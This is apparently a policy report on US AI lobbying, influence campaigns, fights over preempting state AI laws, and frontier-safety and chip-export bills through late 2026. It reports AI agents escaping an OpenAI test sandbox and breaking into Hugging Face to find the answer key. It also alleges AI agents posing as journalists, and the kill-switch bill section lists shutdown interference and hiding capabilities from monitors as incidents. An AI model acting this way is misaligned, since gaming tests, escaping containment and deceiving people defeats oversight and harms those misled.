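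#### What the figures leave out

A company's lobbying total covers every issue on which it lobbies. Meta's includes children's online safety and Andreessen Horowitz's includes cryptocurrency, so the filings don't show how much either company spent on AI. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted 3,570 people who lobbied on AI in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2020, but most also lobbied on other issues. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* tries to separate out AI-related work and estimates that lobbyists received almost $130 million for it in 2025.

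The filings also list the topics a company lobbied on but not the positions it took. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI lobbied on safety oversight and on antitrust protection for companies that share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). It could have been arguing for strong or weak oversight. Depending on how Congress wrote it, antitrust protection might help competitors warn one another about dangerous flaws or cooperate in ways that hurt customers.

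Even the totals are imprecise. A form from the Alliance for Secure AI Action (2026) shows that filers round to the nearest $10,000 and can choose among three accounting methods. Nvidia uses the tax law definition of lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in the Lobbying Disclosure Act.

Some published lobbying totals are probably too high. POGO says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, but their filings add up to $5.79 million. POGO may have added the income of outside lobbying firms, which the companies should already have included in their own expenses. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods, but that seems wrong because the methods affect what each company reports, not the sum of the three reports. Massoglia's figure for OpenAI in the first half of 2025, more than $1.7 million, is higher than the total in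 the filings reported by Axios by a similar proportion.

The largest omission from lobbying filings is spending that influences Congress but does not meet the legal definition of lobbying. CAIP, which had two lobbyists and existed to persuade Congress, had a budget of about $400,000 a quarter in early 2025. It reported $77,591 of lobbying in the first quarter, about a fifth of that budget. The rest presumably went on research, events, press work and running the organisation. The filings of a company that also pays for advertising, trade associations and policy research could leave out an even larger share of its spending on influencing Congress.

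### Influencers, false accounts and an automated news site

Build American AI, the nonprofit in Leading the Future's network, pays for some of the campaigning that does not appear in lobbying reports. In May 2026, Wired reported that the nonprofit was paying TikTok influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat while avoiding technical questions about AI safety. The influencers reached people who might never watch a political advertisement, and some viewers probably thought the message was the influencer's own opinion.

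Paying influencers is legal. On the other side of the debate, the Future of Life Institute similarly funds online creators who make material about AI's risks. Viewers can reasonably expect both groups of creators to say who is paying them. It is harder to find out who is ultimately paying Build American AI's creators, because the nonprofit does not have to name all its donors.

The Midas Project, a watchdog that monitors AI companies, reported something worse in June. It linked Build American AI to a set of sock puppet accounts, which are social media accounts run under false identities. One, called "JonathanDoomer", posed as a genuine critic of AI. It posted pro-China opinions, attacks on innovation and memes that promoted violence as a way to stop AI. Politico later described it as a "strawman for the arguments LTF felt the other side was making". (LTF is Leading the Future.)

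Build American AI replied that the accounts were not a "core part" of its strategy. That is not a denial, and it doesn't address the main objection, which is to the deception rather than the amount spent. Fake accounts that imitate extremists give viewers fabricated evidence, whereas viewers can consider the source of an advertisement that calls AI safety supporters extremists. The accounts could also have harmed people, since somebody might have taken the violent posts seriously. There is no evidence that the accounts changed any votes in Congress, or that many people read them.

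The evidence about a news site called The Wire by Acutus is less clear. In April 2026 an investigation by Model Republic linked the site to Leading the Future and alleged that it used AI agents posing as human journalists to request interviews. The site had published nearly 100 articles, with real quotations from people who apparently thought they were talking to reporters. The articles closely matched Leading the Future's policy goals and attacked researchers and advocates sceptical of rapid AI development.

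Many people want light regulation, so similar opinions would not prove that Leading the Future controlled the site. Using false reporters is serious whoever was responsible, because researchers and officials who agree to interviews need to know that the person asking the questions has professional obligations. A few such incidents could make them more reluctant to talk to real journalists.

### Polls and the wording of questions

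Both sides use polls to persuade members of Congress that their position is popular. Who paid for a poll matters, because a group that commissions one can choose the questions and need not publish a disappointing result. In the Manhattan primary, for example, the rival networks each released polling favourable to their own side.

The answers a poll offers affect its results as much as the question does. In a survey that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, only 5% of American adults supported fast, unregulated development of advanced AI. Few people would choose an option called "unregulated" for any dangerous technology. More would probably have picked "let companies innovate under existing laws", which is closer to what the light-regulation groups say they want.

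Preemption is especially easy to present in a flattering or unflattering way, because the same bill could be described as replacing 50 conflicting sets of rules with one national standard or as Congress canceling a state's protections for children. Most people would probably support the bill under the first description and oppose it under the second.

A pollster can also make an issue seem more important by asking about it in isolation, because a voter can sincerely call it a major concern and still care more about many other things. This may partly explain why AI looked like a major concern in the November exit poll but ranked low when Blue Rose Research compared it with other issues.

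Congress should give more weight to results that recur in polls by organisations with no stake in the outcome. Pew, NBC News and CNBC asked different questions, and all found that more people worry about AI or want stronger rules than the reverse. This is good evidence that regulation is popular in general, but much weaker evidence of support for particular policies. For example, some of the voters who told CNBC they wanted a pause in advanced AI development might have answered differently if the question had mentioned Chinese competitors or a delay of several years.

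### The Tarbell Center and paid journalism

Advocates also care about how journalists cover AI, because congressional staff read the news. Green-Lowe says that after favourable press coverage, staff were more likely to accept a meeting and to take CAIP's proposals seriously. Like most lobby groups, CAIP cultivated reporters and supplied them with facts and contacts.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays and trains reporters through fellowships, which place them in newsrooms that might otherwise be unable to afford an AI specialist. Its funders have included Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, both of which want Congress to take AI's risks more seriously. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, which has covered the AI super PACs in detail.

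*Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) argued in September 2026 that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI's possible harms. The concern about Tarbell resembles the one about think tanks' funders, who can have influence without dictating conclusions. More reporters on the subject will produce more stories about AI's dangers, even if each story is accurate and each editor independent.

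Tarbell responds that its funders have no control over what its journalists report. Transformer gave this some support when it criticised Public First Action for hiding its donors, since a publication that simply served the AI safety movement would have had little reason to embarrass the movement's best-funded political group. The funding still affects which subjects get covered, and newsrooms could help readers judge that effect by naming Tarbell's main funders when a fellow writes about AI policy.

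Donors who favor light regulation could fund their own reporting fellowships, with the same disclosure. Newsrooms that now rely on Tarbell for AI reporters would then have a second source of funding, and readers could compare the reporting from the two groups of fellows.

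## The fight over overriding state AI laws

Congress has twice rejected proposals to override state AI laws since May 2025, first in a budget bill and then in the annual defence bill. Meanwhile, President Trump has tried to discourage such laws by executive order. The proposals in Congress have mostly narrowed.

| Date | Proposal | What states would lose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House budget bill | Enforcement of most AI laws for ten years | Passed the House |
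| June 2025 | Senate budget bill | Some federal broadband money, if they enforced AI laws in the next ten years | Removed, 99 to 1 |
| 29 June 2025 | Compromise between Senators Blackburn and Cruz | The same, for five years and with exceptions | Collapsed within a day or so |
| November 2025 | Addition to the defence bill | Unclear | Left out |
| June 2026 | Draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan | Power to regulate how companies develop AI models, for three years | Revised |
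| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Power to put new duties on developers in three areas | Introduced |
| November 2026 | Trahan's revision | Laws weaker than the federal one | Outline published |

### The moratorium in the budget bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute first proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024, according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, added one to the 2025 budget bill and quickly won over party leaders in both chambers and the White House. The House passed the bill with little argument about the provision. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she hadn't known it was there and would have voted no if she had.

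Budget bills can pass the Senate without 60 votes, but the Byrd Rule limits them to budget matters, and the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on what qualifies. A plain ban on enforcing state AI laws would probably have failed that test. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money, as Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) explains. States that wanted money from BEAD, a $42.45 billion broadband programme, would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. The bill added $500 million to the programme.

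The parliamentarian approved this version, then reopened her review because Democrats thought the wording put the whole $42 billion at risk. She ruled that the condition could apply only to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). This made the threat much weaker, because $500 million shared equally among 50 states is $10 million each, which a large state might give up to keep its AI laws.

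Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, campaigned for the moratorium alongside venture capitalists and technology trade groups. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft also backed it, according to *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium, which reportedly annoyed the White House, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticised it in the New York Times, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

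The opposition was much broader than the AI safety movement. It included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary. The conservative Heritage Foundation also joined, along with unions, faith groups and children's safety groups. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, led a coalition of more than 140 organisations and worked with Encode to track senators' votes (Demand Progress, 2025).

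Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) helped organise the letter from 260 state lawmakers and another from more than 130 advocacy groups. It also helped collect over 25,000 petitions and held a press conference for Republican state lawmakers on the Thursday before the vote, according to MacKenzie's *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*.

### The compromise and the 99 to 1 vote

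Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect state children's online safety laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which stops people from using AI to copy a musician's voice or likeness. On Sunday 29 June, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt both kinds of law.

That evening Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, published *The AI Moratorium* (2025), an analysis of the new text. They pointed out that the text exempted the listed laws only if those laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so nearly all its burden falls on AI companies. Arnold and Bullock concluded that the laws Blackburn wanted to save would probably not survive. Even if a court would read the clause differently, companies could still sue to test it.

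The R Street Institute, which supported the deal, said in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* that it merely named some of the laws the moratorium already exempted. The drafters may have intended this, but that reading doesn't explain why they added the burden test.

On Monday, advocacy groups sent the LawAI analysis to Senate leaders, and the 130 organisations made the same objection in their letter. Steve Bannon, the right-wing podcaster and former Trump strategist, reportedly called Blackburn's office, as did the conservative activist Mike Davis. Davis also says he urged Trump to stay neutral. Cruz refused to remove the burden test, and Blackburn withdrew. She joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in proposing an amendment to strike the whole moratorium, and the Senate passed the amendment early on Tuesday 1 July.

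The 99–1 margin exaggerates how many senators objected to the moratorium. Cruz voted to remove his own provision once he knew he had lost. Neil Chilson, who favours light regulation, described the vote as a way for everyone to save face, according to *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, the only senator to vote no, was apparently voting against every amendment on principle. Few senators wanted to defend a lost cause in public, so the vote doesn't show that 99 of them would reject preemption in another form.

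### The defence bill and the executive order

Guthrie said within days that he would keep trying. In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, set out to add preemption to the defence bill. Trump endorsed the idea on social media, and a coalition of technology companies lobbied for it with Sacks's support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Few other prominent Republicans argued for it at first.

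Much of the earlier coalition returned. Demand Progress organised a letter from more than 250 groups, including Mozilla and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Greene and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri objected again, as did several Republican governors. House Democrats circulated a letter citing a Gallup survey in which 80% of adults wanted government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security, according to Rep. Matsui's office (2025). That result does not necessarily show that people wanted states to write the rules.

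Scalise gave up on 2 December. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes both failures to proposing preemption without a meaningful federal standard. It suggests that Scalise and Cruz were probably willing to negotiate, but that their opening position united opponents who agreed on little else.

Nine days later Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it denied states with "onerous" AI laws any BEAD broadband money left over from building networks. It also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a disclosure standard for AI models and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to issue a policy statement on preemption.

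The order cannot override state laws by itself, and its other measures have a weak legal basis. Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI* notes that the FCC has authority over communications providers, not AI companies. It also questions whether the Commerce Department can legally attach AI conditions to broadband money, since Cruz had tried to get Congress to grant that power.

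The FTC voted 2 to 0 in July 2026 to seek comments on a statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the agency has no such authority.

But states may give way to federal pressure without a court ruling. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast.

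In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House told the state Senate's Republican leader in February that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill, which then died.

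The White House letter is the most likely reason the Utah bill failed, because the bill had met so little resistance before. Colorado is harder to judge because companies were also attacking its law. The pressure doesn't always work. Connecticut's Democratic governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though the industry had asked for a veto, and Fiefia beat a sitting state senator by 39 points in a Republican primary in June.

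### The White House framework and the bills of 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House published the legislative framework called for in the order, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) welcomed its urgency.

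Blackburn welcomed the framework too. Her own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, includes two bills she had long supported, the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act, along with a duty of care for AI developers. In her office's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, she called for "one rulebook for AI". She had sunk the moratorium, but her position had not changed much. When she abandoned the deal with Cruz, she said Congress couldn't block state laws "until" it had passed federal protections for children and privacy.

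In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's June draft would place federal duties on frontier developers in exchange for a three-year freeze on state rules about AI development. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 16 June, 203 legislators from 42 states sent Congress a letter opposing the freeze. A Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican led the effort in collaboration with ARI, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from Sen. Michael Moore's office. The signatories feared that technology companies would use the freeze to challenge other state laws in court.

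Obernolte and Trahan introduced a more precise version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still protect minors, regulate the people and businesses that use AI, set terms for their own purchases and enforce laws that apply to everyone. The act would have left most state AI laws in place but blocked the core of Fiefia's bill. Fiefia still objected to a three-year limit on the states, telling a Washington panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith reports.

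Trahan proposed new terms on 19 November, two weeks after Democrats won the House. Her outline would make the federal law a minimum standard that states could exceed. She has not released the full text, and Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, so she may go ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues.

Under a floor, someone also has to decide which law is more protective. Suppose federal law required incident reports within 30 days and an outside audit, while a state required reports within 15 days but let companies audit themselves. A court that compared the laws clause by clause would keep the state's deadline, but one that compared them as a whole might throw out both state rules.

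Preemption seems unlikely to pass before the new Congress meets in January. The early December talks on the defence bill are mainly about chip exports, and none of the AI bills that Lau and colleagues list as possible additions would override state laws. Scalise told CNBC in July that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do", but his party is about to lose control of the House agenda. Democrats also gained six governorships in November and full control of six more state governments. If this leads to more state AI laws, companies would have a stronger reason to want preemption, although it is becoming harder to get.

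### The arguments for and against

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and AI services cross state lines. A company that offers the same chatbot everywhere may follow the strictest state's rules nationwide, which in effect lets that state's legislators regulate users in the other 49. State laws can also conflict. Schruers gives the example of online safety laws that make companies verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it.

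CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumption about how much state laws slow adoption.

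State legislators proposed 1,134 bills on AI in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to the CCIA estimate. Those totals are a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers because they include bills on matters such as deepfakes and government's own use of AI. National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026) reports that over 40 states introduced about 250 bills on government use in 2025.

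New York and California have shown that states can make their rules more alike without Congress, though other states don't have to follow California. The changes that weakened New York's RAISE Act brought it closer to California's law and also won over Leading the Future. Josh Vlasto cites his group's support for the amended act as proof that it doesn't oppose state laws in principle. That support also suggests that the industry objects to strict rules as well as inconsistent ones.

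Opponents of preemption mostly argue that Congress shouldn't remove the only binding rules before it has written its own. On the Senate floor, Blackburn asked who had passed laws on matters such as children's safety and answered, "The states." *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* argues that Congress can override a bad state law whenever one causes trouble, so it doesn't need to ban them all in advance. The 2025 moratorium would also have stopped states from enforcing laws they already had.

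Some Republicans thought a moratorium would make Congress act. Senator Todd Young of Indiana called it a "hand-forcing mechanism" and favoured one that ended with Trump's term, according to IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress*. Obernolte thought it would give Congress time to legislate. But a freeze could just as easily remove the pressure on Congress to act. Companies that face no state rules have little reason to accept federal ones, and they could lobby to extend the freeze when it expired. A deal that passes federal rules and the override of state laws together avoids this problem.

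Supporters of overriding state laws also say that state rules would help China win the AI race. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation replied that conservatives all want to beat China and "just have different prescriptions for doing so". How much state laws slow American developers depends on what the laws require. Publishing a safety plan takes a company like OpenAI very little effort, but a long approval process before each release could delay it considerably.

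The rival political networks are closer on this issue than their advertising suggests. Brad Carson of Public First Action, who was ARI's president during the 2025 fight, told CNBC he would accept preemption as part of a comprehensive federal law. He took a similar position after the Senate vote, when he said that freezing state laws "without a serious replacement" was a political nonstarter. Leading the Future accepts at least one state law, though its nonprofit, Build American AI, has run social media advertisements asking Congress for a national standard. Both sides could accept preemption in principle and still disagree about every duty the federal law should contain.

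### Whether AI safety groups decided the outcome

Blackburn's change of mind probably decided the Senate fight. Republicans held 53 seats, so the 47 Democrats needed four Republicans to remove the moratorium. Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had already rebelled, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, so Blackburn would have been the fourth.

She already opposed the moratorium before she briefly accepted a compromise on it, so AI safety groups did not convert her. On 18 June, 11 days before the compromise, she joined Cantwell and the attorneys general of Washington and Tennessee at an online event about the moratorium's dangers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

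She also did not share the groups' main concern, catastrophic risk. She said the final text could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) identifies Tennessee's AI laws and her long campaign for children's online safety as her main motives. Other opponents rarely mentioned catastrophic risk in public either.

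The safety groups' strongest claim to influence concerns the day between the deal and her withdrawal. IAPP thinks the letter from the 130 organisations prompted her reversal. Time (2025) points to criticism from children's safety advocates, and Woolf to pressure from Bannon and his allies. Her statement fits the first two explanations better, because she objected that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". But a senator would rather cite a bill's wording than pressure from a podcaster, so her statement doesn't rule out Bannon's influence.

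LawAI and ARI were probably useful in the way Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying predicts. They gave a legislator who already had her own goals a quick legal reading of whether the deal would achieve them. Blackburn's staff or a children's safety group might have spotted the flaw anyway, but they had very little time before the Senate vote. Conservative opposition seems to have been essential, since Democrats could not have removed the moratorium alone. The safety groups' work may have been essential too, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

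They had less to do with preemption being dropped from the defence bill. The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats had enough votes to stop it, and several Republicans were hostile too. Scalise said only that the bill was the wrong place for preemption. ARI's own announcement, *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* (MacKenzie), credits a coalition that included parents, state lawmakers and faith leaders.

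Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* calls the Senate vote more a victory for the technology industry's opponents than for AI safety. It argues that a moratorium only on laws about extreme risks would probably have passed. The FRONTIER Act came close to testing this, because it would have blocked state rules on frontier safety while leaving state protections for children in place. Blackburn's "one rulebook" suggests that some of the 2025 opponents would accept preemption once federal law included the protections they wanted.

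Trahan rewrote her bill after the election and Congress never voted on the original, so the test never happened. State legislators organised against the June draft with ARI's help, but there is no sign yet that the governors, attorneys general and conservative activists who were decisive in 2025 are doing the same.

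## Bills on frontier model safety and chip exports

AI safety advocates have had more success asking Congress to restrict chip exports than asking it to regulate AI developers. By 5 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defence act, while the three main bills on frontier model safety were still in committee.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Central duty | Support and opposition | Furthest stage |
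|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal | Developers submit advanced models to federal testing | – | Referred to Senate Commerce Committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Representatives Lieu and Moran | Developers keep the ability to shut models down, and government can order them to | For: ARI, ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute, the AI Policy Network, the Alliance for Secure AI | Referred to House Homeland Security Committee |
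| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan | Developers publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits | Nine organisations praised it; ARI objected to parts | Referred to House Energy and Commerce Committee |
| GAIN AI Act | Senators Banks and Warren | Chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones | For: ARI, Microsoft. Against: Nvidia, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the White House | Passed the Senate in the 2025 defence bill, then dropped |
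| AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) | Banks and Warren led the Senate effort | No sales of the most advanced chips to China | Against: Nvidia, AMD | Cleared for the final 2026 defence bill |
| Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447, S. 1705) | Representatives Huizenga and Foster, Senator Cotton | Exported chips carry location checks | For: FDD Action, the Foundation for American Innovation. Critical: two chip and technology trade groups | Cleared for the final 2026 defence bill |

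### What the safety bills would require

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to join a testing programme at the Energy Department and, on request, to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). A developer that refused could not release its system and would pay at least $1 million a day.

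The bill does not require a system to pass the tests, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that did badly, at least until Congress acted on the permanent scheme the department would have to propose within 360 days. The bill is milder than the licensing plan the same two senators put forward in 2023. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chair, Ted Cruz, had just spent the summer trying to stop states from regulating AI. There had been no further action on the bill by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

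The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts heavier duties on bigger companies. It measures revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety plan; pay for a yearly outside audit |
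| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a government-licensed verifier that reports at least every six months |

The yearly audit checks whether a company follows its own plan, so a company could pass by following a weak plan. The licensed verifier judges whether the plan is good enough, which under the bill means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. If a verifier valued a model's benefits at $500 billion and estimated a 1% chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, the expected loss would be $100 billion and the model would pass.

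ARI objected to this test within a day of the bill's release, according to the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government. It also disliked the bill's narrow focus on catastrophic risk, which Anthropic has long favoured. A rule against any risk of catastrophe would ban every frontier model, so some weighing of risks against benefits is unavoidable. But the developer will usually know most about a model's benefits and has an incentive to overestimate them.

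The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan then split it up, partly because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. The House Science Committee approved eleven of the resulting bills in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a combined vote in December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still lists the act as pending in committee.

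### How the AI Kill Switch Act would work

Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer others an AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security would require these companies to keep the technical ability to stop the system, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts.

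The department could use that ability only after a "covered incident". Unintended behaviour that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage would count. So would a system interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding a capability from its monitors or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, even if nobody is hurt.

If an AI agent that helps run a power grid started ignoring its operator's instructions, the developer would have 15 days to report it. The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence, could order a response in proportion to the danger, up to a full shutdown. The company would then have to preserve the model and its activity records, warn the model's users and confirm that it had followed the order, which the department would verify.

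A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail, and the company could go to a federal appeals court. The fine for defying an order would be up to $20 million a day. A company that only just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from the system, so the maximum fine would quickly exceed what it earned by holding out.

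### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from one of its tests and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Lieu writes in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026) that OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no internet access. After escaping, the agents took tens of thousands of actions online and entered Hugging Face's servers to find the test's answer key.

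Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act two days later, and Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day. Both sets of sponsors mentioned the break-in. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) said the Kill Switch Act "addresses the problems" the break-in had caused.

That is doubtful. The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and this one began inside an evaluation, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents left the sandbox, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the agents used an unreleased OpenAI model, which would fall outside the bill anyway because it had no customers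 or revenue.

The FRONTIER Act fits this incident better. It lists loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, with no exception for testing, and companies would have to report whether an incident involved their internal use of a model. OpenAI would probably have had 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the bill, said this was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Yet companies would file these reports confidentially, and Congress would get anonymised, combined information once a year, starting in 2028.

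#### Whether the groups were ready for it

The sponsors had written most of both bills before the break-in became public. The Kill Switch Act's text has a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), whose opening title covers frontier AI, is stamped 2 June. The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, calls Lieu the first member of Congress to draft legislation in direct response to the incident, but the stamp on his bill suggests that he had already drafted it and then wrote a new press release for it.

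The groups also had existing public demand to draw on. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reports that 65% of Americans had told pollsters earlier in the year that the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, but that is weaker evidence because few people would oppose one.

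The evidence favours the view that groups that were already prepared used a real event. The event brought their bills much attention, but four months later neither bill had left its first committee.

### From an open letter to a White House accord

On 28 July, a week after the break-in was disclosed, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning the use of AI systems to build better ones. Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit led by Page Hedley and Steven Adler, provided organisational support. Collecting so many signatures from rival companies in a week would be difficult, so the work may well have started before the disclosure. The Stanford Review describes the letter as one step in a campaign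 coordinated by effective altruists.

Unlike advocacy groups, the signatories worked on the systems they were worried about. Another insider, Jacob Coxon, drew even more attention in September when he resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". According to the Stanford Review, 27 members of Congress reposted his statement.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the government and the leading developers to limit the speed of AI development together. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division endorsed it within hours. In a second part in November, Amodei proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger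 model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

The power to block training would go well beyond the pending bills. The Risk Evaluation Act restricts the release of a system, and the Kill Switch Act applies once a company is selling one. Neither would stop a company from training a dangerous model and using it internally. Trahan has moved somewhat closer to Amodei's position. Her November revision of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build other AI systems, according to Lau and colleagues. Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December.

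The administration preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

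The accord will probably put auditors in place sooner than the FRONTIER Act could, because the act's audits would begin a year after it became law. But the accord is voluntary, so a company could abandon its commitments without paying a fine, while the act would impose fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continued. The next president could also drop the accord, much as Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI.

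The accord lets opponents of legislation say that companies are already doing what the bills would require. It may also help supporters, because a company that already pays for outside audits loses little from a law requiring them and may want that law to bind its competitors.

### Nvidia and the chip bills

The chip bills also met powerful opposition, which won in 2025. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the defence bill on 2 September (Congressional Record, 2025). The act would have required chipmakers to fill outstanding American orders before selling to China, and barred them from offering foreign buyers a better price (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025).

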